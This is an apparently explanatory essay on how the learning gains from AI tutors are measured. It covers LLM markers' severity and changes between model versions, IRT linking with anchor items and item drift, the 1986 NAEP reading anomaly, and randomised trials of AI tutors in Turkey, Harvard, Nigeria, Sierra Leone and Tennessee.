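Averaging repeated marks mainly improves consistency. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each, and 11 of them do the same with 1,400 American essays. One or two rounds of marking were enough for good consistency on the Brazilian essays. But even the best model beat a second trained person at matching trained human marks on only one of the four sets of American essays. Combining different models may not help either, because averaging can't remove an error they all share, as *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes.

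Studies of learning can easily confuse reliable scores with valid ones. In *Learning-Aware Reliability Estimation for Tutor Skill Assessment Using Large Language Models*, Borchers, Thomas and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to mark answers that 985 student tutors gave before and after short training lessons. The open-ended questions had a reliability of 0.733, compared with 0.652 for multiple-choice questions, and scores rose by about 4.4% on average. They say that validity is beyond the paper's scope, so the study can't establish that the rise reflects better tutoring.

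*Using LLMs to Detect Growth in Computational Thinking in Introductory Physics* (2026) describes a safer procedure, in which the researchers compared a model's marks with human marks for 50 students before using the model on all 936. To support a claim about growth, such a check should include answers from both before and after the teaching, in case the model marks beginners' work more generously than experienced students'.

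### A gain from a more lenient marker

Severity is a marker's general tendency to give low marks. The many-facet Rasch model treats it as a separate quantity alongside ability and difficulty. Peh and colleagues write the model as

ln(Pₖ/Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − λ − τₖ

Pₖ is the chance that an answer gets k marks rather than some other number. The person's ability is θ, the item's difficulty is δ and the marker's severity is λ, while τₖ shows how hard it is to get from k − 1 marks to k. If every answer is simply right or wrong, τ can be set to 0, and the model becomes

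logit(p) = θ − δ − λ

where p is the chance that the marker accepts the answer.

Suppose a child with an ability of 0 explains 20 answers of difficulty 0, and the tutor's severity is 0. The logit is 0, p is 0.5, and the child can expect 10 marks. Over the next two weeks the child learns nothing, but the company updates the tutor's model and the tutor's severity falls to −1.39. On a second quiz of equal difficulty, the logit is 0 − 0 − (−1.39) = 1.39, p is 0.8, and the child can expect 16 marks. The child could also expect 16 marks if the tutor's severity had stayed at 0 and the child's ability had risen to 1.39.

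Models differ in severity. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, found that nine models rating hate speech differed systematically from people in severity and in how they used the rating scale. When 12 models marked Sunkavalli's Brazilian essays out of 1,000, the most lenient model's average mark was 219 points higher than the most severe model's. Yet all 12 had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, because adding a constant to every mark doesn't change the correlation. A company that picked its marker by correlation alone would not notice the difference in severity.

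New versions of a model can also mark differently from old ones. These are the average changes when the newer model marked the same essays:

| Older and newer model | Change in marks out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The 133-point drop is 0.74 SD of the human marks, several times larger than the effect of a typical teaching programme on an independent test. The change from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite was 1.57 Rasch units, slightly more than in the invented example, although essay marks are not directly comparable with right-or-wrong answers. The human marks came from practice websites that don't identify the markers, so we can't be sure how harsh each model is compared with a trained examiner, but this doesn't affect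 the comparisons between models.

In a randomised trial, a general change in how strictly the AI marks raises or lowers both groups' marks, so it largely cancels out of the difference between them, provided the same version marks both. A family following one child's progress has no comparison group, so they could mistake a change in marking for a change in learning.

The tutor could avoid the problem by keeping the child's first answers and marking both quizzes together, using the same version of the model and hiding the dates. For longer programmes, Casabianca and colleagues recommend regularly re-scoring a fixed set of answers, as testing companies do with human raters. In Sunkavalli's data, re-marking 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, but detecting the smallest took about 100. On average, a correction based on 100 human-marked essays removed almost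 all of the false 133-point drop.

Subtracting the same number of points from every essay can't fix every marking error, because a marker may be lenient with some learners and severe with others. Compared with human raters, the models marked weak writers more generously than strong ones on two of the four sets of American essays, and did the opposite on another set. Marking that favours weak work makes real progress look smaller, even after the subtraction.

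## How can scores from changing tests be compared?

If the tutor marks both quizzes with the same version of its model, a change in marking can't explain the child's rise from 10 right answers to 16, but an easier second quiz still could. To rule that explanation out, test developers place both quizzes on a common scale, where a score stands for the same ability whichever quiz the child took. Relating the scores of two tests is called linking. Equating, the strictest kind, makes scores from two forms (versions) of a test interchangeable.

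Giving the same 20 questions twice would avoid the problem, but some of the gain would come from practice. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (2025), a review of ways to produce test questions, reports that people who retake a test of cognitive ability gain an average of 0.37 to 0.42 SD when the questions are identical and 0.22 to 0.23 SD when they take an alternate form. A child who has gone over the first quiz with the tutor would probably gain more.

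### Each quiz has its own zero

Item response theory doesn't by itself make scores from different tests comparable. In logit(p) = a(θ − b), only the difference between ability (θ) and difficulty (b) matters, so analysts have to choose where zero is, usually at the average ability of the people who took the test. If a group of children improves by 0.5 and the analyst calibrates each quiz separately, the group's average is 0 both times and the second quiz's items look 0.5 easier. If all those items are new, nobody knows how hard they would have looked before the lessons, so the analyst can't tell whether the children improved or the second quiz was easier.

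The unit is just as arbitrary, since analysts usually set the SD of ability to 1 each time. Converting an ability from the second scale to the first therefore takes two constants:

θ on the first scale = A × (θ on the second scale) + B

A adjusts the unit and B adjusts the zero point. The group's average is 0 on the second scale and B on the first, so B is the group's gain.

The choice of zero affects individuals too. In *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026), the same person's estimated ability moved by 69% of the spread of scores when the group around them changed and the items were recalibrated. A tutor that recalibrates its items every month on its current pupils could report a loss for a child who has learned a lot, just because stronger pupils had joined.

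### What two tests can share

To find A and B, an analyst must link the two tests through either people or questions. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) describes the main designs for doing this.

In a single-group design, the same people take both forms. Any difference in their scores then comes from the forms, as long as nobody's ability changes in between and nobody gets tired or benefits from practice. A counterbalanced version reduces the effects of fatigue and practice by having half the group take one form first and half take the other first. The tutor can't compare the forms using its own pupils' quizzes from before and after the lessons, because the lessons were meant to change their ability. It would need other children to take both quizzes within a few days.

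An equivalent-groups design splits people at random and gives each half a different form of the test. Suppose children who take the first quiz average 10 and children who take the second average 12. The second quiz is then about two marks easier, and two of the six marks the tutor's pupil gained came from the easier quiz. The design assumes the halves are equally able, which is only roughly true of small groups. With 50 children in each half and an SD of 5 marks, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 5 × √(2/50) = 1 mark, so the true difference could easily be anything from zero to four.

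The adjustment should also be the same for everyone who takes the test. If the second quiz mentions "trading slices", it may be two marks easier for the tutor's pupils but one mark harder for other children, and then no single correction would suit both groups.

The third design lets the groups differ in ability but gives them some questions in common. The analyst uses these anchor items to estimate how much the groups differ in ability, and from that works out how much the forms differ in difficulty. Paek, Park and colleagues (2014), in *A Comparison of Three IRT Approaches to Examinee Ability Change Modeling*, studied the version closest to the tutor's situation, in which one group takes two tests at different times, each with its own questions plus a common anchor set. The comparison depends on the anchors' properties staying the same from one occasion to the next, which Chen (2013), in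 *Remove or Keep*, calls a critical assumption.

When there are no anchors and the groups differ, analysts sometimes use other information about the test-takers, such as school grades. Vařejková, Martinková and Potužníková (2026) explain in *Sequential generalized kernel equating* that this requires students with the same grades to have the same spread of scores on a given form, whichever group they belong to. This assumption fails if one group's teachers graded more generously. It can also fail if the extra information is a score from another test that came in several forms. In their simulations, equating that other test first reduced the error, particularly when it was closely related to the main one. A tutor that used its own earlier quiz scores this way would need to equate them first.

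### What if every learner gets a different test?

Suppose a tutor writes 20 questions for Ana and another 20 for Sam, and no other child sees them. Ana gets 16 right and Sam gets 10. The analyst can add 1 to Ana's ability and 1 to the difficulty of each of her questions without changing the gap between them (θ − b), so the model fits her answers exactly as well as before. The analyst could add any other number instead, and a different number for Sam. The answers are therefore consistent with Ana being far ahead of Sam or far behind. Testing more children in this way doesn't help, because each child adds 20 more questions of unknown difficulty. The same problem arises in comparing one child's two quizzes if they share no questions and nobody else takes them.

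A few shared questions are enough to start comparing scores from different tests. *Group-Level Inference with Micro-Assessments* (2026) describes very short tests drawn from one pool of questions, where older students get the harder questions more often. Neighbouring year groups still receive some of the same questions by chance, and these serve as anchors for comparing their scores. An AI tutor could get a similar result by reusing some of its questions with other children instead of writing every question afresh.

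The alternative is to assume that both quizzes are random draws from the same source and so equally hard on average. Any two quizzes will still differ by chance. If item difficulties have an SD of 1, the difference between the average difficulties of two 20-item quizzes has an SD of √(2/20), or about 0.32. The assumption also fails if a model writes the first quiz from a general description of fractions and the second with two weeks of lessons in its prompt, because the source has changed.

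### A gain measured with four anchors

Suppose a large group of children takes one quiz before the lessons and another afterwards, and four questions, called anchors, appear on both. The analyst calibrates each quiz separately, setting the group's average ability to 0 each time. All the questions discriminate equally. The last two columns show what happens if the tutor rehearsed the fourth anchor during the lessons.

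| Anchor | Difficulty before | Difficulty after | Change | After, with anchor 4 rehearsed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −1.3 |
| Average | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

Without rehearsal, every anchor looks 0.5 easier. The questions haven't changed, so the children must have improved by 0.5:

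gain = average difficulty before − average difficulty after = 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5

The analyst can now add 0.5 to the difficulty of every new item on the second quiz, which places the whole quiz on the first quiz's scale.

With rehearsal, the fourth anchor is a further 0.8 easier. As one of four anchors, it adds 0.8/4 = 0.2 to the estimated gain, which becomes 0.7. This assumes that the unit is the same on both quizzes (A = 1). A common method also estimates the unit, by comparing the spread of the anchors' difficulties on each quiz. Rehearsal shrinks that spread from 0.74 to 0.51, so A becomes about 1.43 and the estimated gain about 1.0, twice the true gain.

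Using only the fourth anchor would be even worse, because the gain would seem to be 1.3 and the other three anchors would seem to have become 0.8 harder. *Differential Item Functioning* warns that a badly chosen anchor can hide a problem in some items and create an apparent one in others.

Real tests use more than four anchors. *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions* (2026) cites a comparison in which five anchors alongside 45 other questions gave poor results but ten or more worked well. In its own simulations, fewer than 100 test-takers were too few, and anchors with high discrimination greatly improved the link. But overlap with the lessons can also raise discrimination, so a company that picked its most discriminating items as anchors might choose the ones that mention "trading slices".

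### Why do items drift?

Item drift is a change over time in a test question's difficulty or other properties for people of the same ability. The best-documented cause is leaking, where test-takers memorise questions and pass them on. Leaked questions become easier and worse at distinguishing stronger from weaker test-takers, according to several studies cited in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*. Success on one leaked question also better predicts success on another, because people who have seen one have often seen several.

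Changes outside the test can also make a question easier or harder. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* describes a science question about acid rain that NAEP used four times between 1978 and 1988. It became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because students knew more science. Questions can also become harder as their content becomes dated. Changes in when a topic is taught matter too. If schools start teaching fractions with different denominators in March instead of May, questions on that topic will look easier in an April test.

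A tutor may teach to the anchor questions themselves. A human teacher who never sees the anchors can't do this deliberately, but an AI tutor may have every answer from the first quiz on file. Going over an anchor that a child got wrong is sensible teaching, but it also makes that question unreliable for comparing scores. This is most likely to happen with the anchors that most need explaining.

With an AI system, an item can drift even when its text stays the same. A new model or prompt may change the instructions around the question, the hints, or how the child has to enter a fraction. A more lenient marker also makes every question it marks look easier.

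### The reading scores of 1986

Reading scores for 9- and 17-year-olds fell so steeply between 1984 and 1986 that NAEP officials suspected the test. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) report in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* that 13-year-olds improved slightly. The researchers ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control, but they could not rule out several changes to the assessment as causes or tell from the existing data how much each had mattered.

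*NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports the conclusions of a panel of 15 experts appointed by the US Education Department. The 1986 test took place 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 test and included more background questions, which may have hurt weaker students most. The 1984 scores may also have been unusually high. One panel member, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, thought the decline in scores was real and pointed to the shift away from phonics in the early grades. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that changes in curriculum "just don't happen that fast".

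NAEP tested students again in 1988 to check the 1986 drop in reading scores. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, by Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990), concluded that reading had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986 and had recovered by 1988. Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, reports that the large drop probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. Zwick (1992), in *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends*, also mentions changes in question order. The 1990 report's best-known advice was "When measuring change, do not change the measure." The report still described the 1986 results as "not fully understood", and NAEP again left them out of its trends.

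Chall's objection was reasonable, because a real decline in reading would also have lowered the scores. The artifact became the much more likely explanation only after another round of testing. NAEP had reused old questions as anchors, but changing what surrounded them was probably enough to produce a false decline. A tutor could cause the same problem by asking an anchor question at the start of the first quiz and after 15 harder questions on the second. A family using the tutor would have no national sample to check the scores against.

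After the anomaly, NAEP separated its main assessment, which could follow changes in what schools teach, from a long-term trend assessment that kept the same booklets and procedures. When the trend assessment needed updating in 2004, NAEP ran the old and new procedures side by side. Haertel (2016) notes in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* that the results differed by only a few points. A company could do the same when it replaces its tutor's model by randomly giving some children the old version of a quiz and some the new.

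### How is drift detected?

The simplest check is to plot each anchor's difficulty after the teaching against its difficulty before. Anchors that have kept their properties fall close to a straight line, and the analyst investigates any that are far from it. Software can repeat this automatically. Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, fit a provisional line, remove the 10% of anchors furthest from it and fit the line again, up to five times. They then use a robust method to limit the influence of any remaining outliers. They require the set of anchors to stay the same as a whole, but individual anchors can change.

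In the example with one rehearsed anchor, such a procedure would probably remove that anchor and recover the gain of 0.5. But like the robust estimate of impact, it works only if most of the items are sound. If the tutor had rehearsed three of the four items equally, the procedure would remove the sound one and raise the estimate from 1.1 to 1.3.

Detecting drift also takes a lot of data. *Recovering Stranded Discrimination in Knowledge Tracing* (2026) examined records from ASSISTments, an online tutoring platform. In the dataset with the strongest drift, a typical question had 48 answers spread over ten periods. With that little data, a question's success rate would have to jump from 50% to 92% within one period for the change to be detectable. Detecting a moderate, gradual drift would take roughly 100,000 answers per question. Most of a tutor's questions will never get close to that many,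 so a failure to detect drift is weak evidence that they are stable.

Some linking methods tolerate drift better than others. Engels, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2025), in *A comparison of linking methods for longitudinal designs with the 2PL model*, simulated tests given on three occasions. Without drift, fitting one model to all the answers together was most accurate. With drift, calibrating each occasion separately and then linking them was better, and linking each occasion to the next generally worked better than linking all three at once. An analyst therefore needs some idea of whether the items have drifted before choosing a method.

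Bilicioglu Gunes and Zeybekoglu Yesil (2026) report a more reassuring result in *Examining the joint impact of missing data mechanisms and item parameter drift*. They let up to 20% of the anchors drift by up to 0.50. Drift alone made the link less precise but caused no meaningful bias. When test-takers also skipped questions in a way that depended on who they were, the error was much larger, and exceeded the sum of the errors from drift and skipping separately. Children using a tutor at home may well skip questions they find hard. Whether a bias is meaningful also depends on the purpose of the test. If a fifth of the anchors become 0.5 easier, a plain average overstates the gain by 0.1. That may not matter much to an exam board, but it is as large as the typical effect of a teaching programme on a broad test.

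Measuring change in one child, the tutor's usual task, is even harder. *Adaptive Measurement of Change in the Context of Item Parameter Drift* (2025) simulated adaptive tests, which choose each question to suit the person's ability, on two occasions. Drift in the questions' difficulty produced false changes, which grew with the number of drifted questions a person received. Drift could also hide or exaggerate a real change, depending on whether the drift and the change went in the same direction. The paper recommends confirming that there is no drift before measuring change, but this is impossible for questions that only one child has answered.

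### Should an anchor that became easier be discarded?

Suppose the fourth anchor is 2/3 + 1/6 and the other three are questions about which of two fractions is larger. The tutor spent most of the two weeks on adding fractions with different denominators. The fourth anchor becomes 1.3 easier and the others 0.5 easier, just as they did when the tutor rehearsed the question, but now the extra 0.8 is learning that the lessons were meant to produce.

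If the analyst discards that anchor, the estimated gain is 0.5, which leaves out the children's progress in adding fractions. If the analyst keeps it, but the tutor had drilled 2/3 + 1/6 until everyone remembered 5/6, the estimate of 0.7 counts a memorised answer as learning. The four difficulties are the same whether the children learned or memorised, so no rule based only on those difficulties can be right in both cases. An analyst who removes outliers automatically is in effect assuming that uneven change is never learning. That is usually sensible for an exam that has to keep its scale steady from month to month, but much less sensible for a study of whether teaching worked.

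The analyst can settle this with new questions on the same skill, as with uneven gains on a quiz. The same children could answer several more addition questions, such as 3/4 + 1/8 in a different setting, after the analyst has tested the questions on other children to measure their difficulty. Without such questions, it seems best to report both 0.5 and 0.7, and to set the rule for removing anchors before anyone sees the results.

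Anchors can also all shift together without broad learning. Coaching raises scores on tests of cognitive ability by 0.33 to 0.64 SD, according to *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*. The studies it reviews found that practice and coaching don't make particular items stand out, yet the gains don't extend to broader abilities. People seem to learn better strategies for that kind of question. An analyst checking for drifting anchors would miss this, because an advantage that is the same on every item doesn't make any anchor drift relative to the others.

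### Watching a whole bank of questions

The Duolingo English Test, an online exam of English proficiency, has the problem on a much larger scale. AI writes its questions, human experts review them, and the ones that do well in a pilot enter a bank from which an adaptive test selects. von Davier, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)*, describe the dashboard that Duolingo uses to monitor this bank. One of its main measures is

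effective bank size = items of a given type in the bank / items of that type used in each test

A bank of 800 questions can supply 40 tests of 20 questions each before repeating a question, so its effective size is 40. The recommended minimum for important exams is 20. An adaptive test uses some questions far more than others, so the effective size is multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that reflects how evenly the test uses the bank. A factor of 0.25 would reduce the effective size from 40 to 10. Another common limit is that no question should appear in more than about 20% of tests.

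One suggestion for catching drift is to track each question's difficulty and response times. A suitable tool is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which keeps a running total of departures from the expected value. Random ups and downs mostly cancel, but a small shift in one direction adds up until the total crosses a threshold. If test-takers start to answer a question faster and more accurately, it may have leaked, and experts then decide whether to retire it.

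Test accuracy and security trade off against each other. In simulations from *Stochastic Constrained Test Assembly for AI-Enabled Assessment Systems* (von Davier, 2026), methods that always chose the most informative questions relied on about 120 out of 1,000 and left the rest essentially unused. Heavy use of a few questions gives people more chances to learn them. Spreading use more evenly reduced this concentration by a third but made the tests 27% less informative.

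Jewsbury and colleagues use the same exam to show how a changing question bank can keep one scale. They calibrated four quarters of data separately, each with tens of thousands of questions and hundreds of thousands of test-takers, and linked them through the questions that the quarters shared. The question difficulties from this method correlated at 0.998 with those from a single analysis of all the data. This is good evidence that linking separate calibrations works, but it doesn't show that the shared questions stayed equally hard, because the single analysis also uses one fixed difficulty for each question all year. If coaching had made most of the shared questions slightly easier, the change would have appeared in both analyses as an improvement in English.

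Bank monitoring mostly guards against questions passing from one test-taker to another. An AI tutor with access to the bank could teach from every question in it, even while each question's exposure in tests stayed well below 20%. The company would have to store its anchors where the teaching model can't read them and keep the children's answers to those anchors out of lesson planning.

### Can AI replace the anchors?

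One option is to have AI write a near-copy of each anchor, with new numbers and a new setting, so that no child sees the same question twice and can simply remember the answer. But according to the review of item generation, people often improve almost as much on an alternate form that differs only on the surface as they would on the original form. A near-copy may also be easier or harder than intended, and the analyst would then mistake the difference for learning or forgetting.

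Another option is to predict each question's difficulty from its content. Duolingo does this for new questions, then corrects the predictions as answers come in. In von Davier's simulations, the difficulty estimate for a new question starts with a standard error of 0.3 to 0.5. If it is 0.4 and the errors are independent, they partly cancel across a 20-question quiz. The quiz's average difficulty then has a standard error of 0.4/√20, or about 0.09, and the difference between two such quizzes has a standard error of about 0.13. That is precise enough for a rough comparison, though too imprecise to detect a small gain. But the errors may well not be independent. If the predictions don't account for what the tutor has taught, they will overestimate the difficulty of every question that resembles the lessons.

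A third approach replaces the people who would normally take both tests with imaginary ones. In one experiment, three OpenAI models estimated the chance that a typical first-year medical student would correctly answer each of about 220 questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. They did the same for four more advanced groups, up to first-year residents. The questions were then divided into two forms. The analysis converted the models' estimates into an ability for each imaginary group on each form and used these abilities to calculate A and B. The correct values were known to be A = 1 and B = 0 because about 1,500 real examinees had already answered all the questions.

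The estimates of A were never off by more than 0.03. The estimates of B were less accurate, and their error reached 0.11 when the average difficulties of the two forms differed by 0.25, so the method missed nearly half of the difference. The error fell below 0.05 only when the forms differed by 0.10 or less. The 95% ranges for B were up to 0.45 wide.

This is a problem for measuring learning because the constant B contains the gain. The method works best when the forms are almost equally hard, which is when an analyst least needs it. It also used item difficulties and discriminations from real answers, so it can't link two quizzes that only one child has taken. Its advantage is that the tests don't need a shared anchor, which could leak. For large exams it may become a useful check on ordinary anchors, but it isn't yet accurate enough to replace them.

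### When the test is a conversation

Some newer tests have no fixed questions. For example, a student can work on a science problem with an AI partner, and the student's side of the conversation provides evidence of how well they collaborate. Each reply from the AI partly determines what the student can show next, so two students may face quite different tests, as may one student tested before and after a model update.

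Hao (2026), in *Semantic Variability of LLM-Generated Replies Across LLMs*, measured how much replies depend on the model. Four OpenAI models replied 100 times to each of 61 messages from real online conversations between pairs of people solving science problems. Software then scored how similar the replies were in meaning. When the models saw only the message, replies from the same model had an average similarity of 0.75 to 0.78, while replies from different models averaged only 0.44 to 0.60. Including the earlier conversation barely narrowed the gap. Models from the same family were more alike than models from different generations, so a minor update may disrupt score comparisons less than a major one.

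Replies can differ in meaning without making a test harder. One AI partner might ask "Why do you think so?" and another "What would happen if we doubled it?", and both could give a student a fair chance to explain. Hao did not score any students, so his results show that test conditions change with the model, but not how much scores would change. He suggests adding fixed rules, reply templates or automatic checks to keep the important parts of the conversation the same. A developer could test whether that is enough by randomly assigning students to the old and new models and comparing their scores, as in an equivalent-groups design.

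## What have trials of AI tutors measured?

Researchers have run randomised trials of AI tutors in settings as different as Harvard physics classes and government schools in Sierra Leone. In nearly all of them, someone other than the tutor provided the test, so the trials have rarely involved the worst case in the fractions example, where one model teaches, writes the quiz and marks it. But the tests range from a few questions on the lesson just finished to a benchmark covering years of mathematics, so what a gain means depends on the test.

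Three of the best-known trials came out in 2024 and 2025. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students who practised mathematics with or without a chatbot. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI tutor with Harvard physics classes. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a World Bank programme in Nigeria in which teachers guided students through English sessions with Microsoft Copilot.

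Larger trials followed in 2026. Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial of Google's tutor in Sierra Leone. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tracked 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years as they tried Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the learning website Khan Academy. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, studied 2,379 students at an American university.

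Two other trials from 2026 measured the outcome in useful ways. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested American undergraduates twice, a week apart. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) used a test that an AI marked and teachers then checked. In the table, positive results favour the students who had the AI tutor.

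| Trial | Who wrote and marked the test | AI available in the test? | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues (Turkey) | Exam made for the study | No | Straight after practice | −17% with a plain chatbot; about 0 with a guarded one |
| Kestin and colleagues (Harvard) | Researchers' test of the lesson | No | Straight after the lesson | About twice the gain of the ordinary class |
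| De Simone and colleagues (Nigeria) | Test made for the study | No | After six weeks of sessions | 0.31 SD overall; 0.23 SD in English |
| Google & Fab AI (Sierra Leone) | An outside company wrote and scored it | No | After eight weeks of lessons | 0.26 SD |
| Oreopoulos and Low (Tennessee) | The school district's standard test, scored by computer | No | End of each term | 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |
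| Liu and colleagues (US university) | Each instructor's own grades | Possibly, in coursework | End of the semester | −0.37 SD |
| Contractor and Reyes (US college) | Researchers' multiple-choice test | No | Same day; a week later | 0.28 SD; 0.21 SD |
| Harrison and colleagues (England) | Test matched to the curriculum; AI marked it and teachers checked | Not stated | After four weeks | 0.33 SD |

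### When practice scores and exam scores disagree

The Turkish students practised with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, with a guarded version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, or with no AI. They then took an exam without AI. During practice, the plain-chatbot group scored 48% higher than the group without AI, and the guarded group 127% higher. On the exam, the plain-chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group that had practised without AI. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, suggests that students used the chatbot as a "crutch".

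The guarded version largely avoided this loss, but *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out that avoiding a loss is not the same as producing a gain. The guarded group more than doubled its practice scores but then did no better alone than students who had never had AI. A company that reported practice scores as learning would have been wrong about both versions.

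All three groups had worked on the same material, so none had an obvious advantage in the exam from knowing it better. The result is therefore fairly good evidence of what students could do alone. It gives little indication of how long the loss would last, because the exam came straight after the practice.

Access to AI doesn't always lower unaided scores. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. One group could use any AI tool and the other could use none. Both groups then answered five questions without AI. About a week later, they took another test and wrote an essay, again without AI. The AI group scored 0.28 SD higher on the first test and 0.21 SD higher on the second, though the second difference fell short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068).

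Rule-breaking also inflated the AI group's lead on the first test. Students in that group were 9.6 percentage points more likely to report breaking the rules, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that rule-breaking accounts for roughly a fifth of the lead. Nobody broke the rules on the delayed test a week later, so that test is probably more trustworthy, even though its result is less certain statistically.

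Students who mostly had the AI write for them produced first essays that graders rated 1.50 SD above the comparison group's. A week later, when they wrote without the AI, they scored 0.14 SD below the comparison group. Students who mostly asked the AI to explain things were only 0.09 SD ahead on the first essay and 0.23 SD ahead on the second. However, only 9% of the AI users, probably about seven people, delegated their writing. They also chose to use the AI that way, so they might have learned less even without it.

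Experiments that randomly steer people towards one way of using an AI avoid this last problem. Contractor and Reyes found six that encouraged students to use the AI as a tutor instead of letting it do the work. In four, later test scores rose by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. In one of the other two, students learned no more from a tutor with built-in support than from ordinary ChatGPT. In the other, written guidance led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam scores.

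Restricting students' access to the AI can even lower their scores. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports a trial in which 334 university students prepared for an exam and were paid for good results. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD on average, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who first had to read on their own. A tutor's design and students' performance while using it therefore seem to be unsafe guides to what students will be able to do without it.

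### Tests of what the lessons covered

Kestin and colleagues tested students on the lesson itself. Such a test can favor one group if only that group has seen the material it covers, but their design mostly avoids this problem. Each student took one physics lesson in class and another with the AI tutor, in random order. According to KQED, both versions used the same activities, and Kestin gave the tutor the feedback notes prepared for the class. A question that closely followed the activities would therefore have been about equally familiar to both groups.

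The tutored students gained about twice as much, which is good evidence that they learned more of that day's physics. The comparison was also demanding, because the class used active learning, in which students solve problems together, rather than a traditional lecture. But an immediate test can't show whether the advantage lasted until the end of term. The result also doesn't show how well students would learn from a general-purpose chatbot, since the researchers built this tutor for the course and gave it their own teaching notes.

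In Nigeria, the measured gain depended on what the test covered. The headline gain was 0.31 SD on a test of English, knowledge of AI and digital skills, but the gain in English, the programme's main aim, was 0.23 SD. Students who had spent six weeks using Copilot would naturally know more about AI than students who hadn't. That knowledge is real, but it is close to what Slavin and Madden called treatment-inherent content, so the smaller figure is more useful to a reader interested in English.

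The World Bank's blog post about the programme, *From chalkboards to chatbots*, reports that participants also did better in their ordinary end-of-year exams, which covered topics well beyond the six weeks of sessions. This is better evidence of broad learning than a higher score on the study's own test, but it doesn't show how much the AI contributed. The after-school sessions gave participants extra time on English. According to ICTworks, teachers also opened each session with a suggested prompt, mentored the students as they worked and led a short discussion at the end. An after-school English class without computers might have produced some of the same improvement.

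### Tests from outside the tutoring company

Google and Fab AI separated the tutor from the test more carefully. They randomly assigned 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 students, either to ordinary mathematics lessons or to lessons in which students used Google's Gemini model for half the time. Students worked in pairs, usually with one typing and the other taking notes. Google and Fab AI hired an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, to write, administer and score the tests, citing Cheung and Slavin's review of inflated effects as the reason.

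Half of the questions covered topics taught during the trial, and the rest covered the wider curriculum and material from earlier grades. This mix is a sensible compromise between over-alignment and under-alignment. Both groups of classrooms followed the same national curriculum, so few questions should have covered material that only one group had been taught. Oxford MeasurEd then used item response theory to put the tests from before and after the trial on one scale, without knowing which students had used Gemini.

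The students with Gemini finished 0.26 SD ahead. Their lead is unlikely to come from Gemini's style of wording or marking, because Gemini had no part in the test. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with 3.0 Pro partway through, but this changed only the teaching. The main weakness is that the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. Teachers also planned the lessons and wrote the opening prompts, so the result reflects the combined effect of teacher and tutor.

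The Tennessee trial measured learning with the MAP test, which is published by the testing organisation NWEA and which the district already gives to all its students three times a year. Within each of the 18 schools, Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose grades in which students who had fallen behind in mathematics would use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during their daily remedial sessions. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year more in the chosen grades than in the others.

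Although this test is independent of the tutor, it influences what students practise. Khan Academy imports each student's MAP scores and uses them to set practice in the four areas of mathematics that MAP reports. Students never practise the actual MAP questions this way, but they may spend more of their time on what MAP covers, as Koretz described in schools preparing for state exams. Before the trial, Oreopoulos and Low also registered Tennessee's annual state test as a main outcome. When those results are available, they will help show how far the gain extends beyond MAP.

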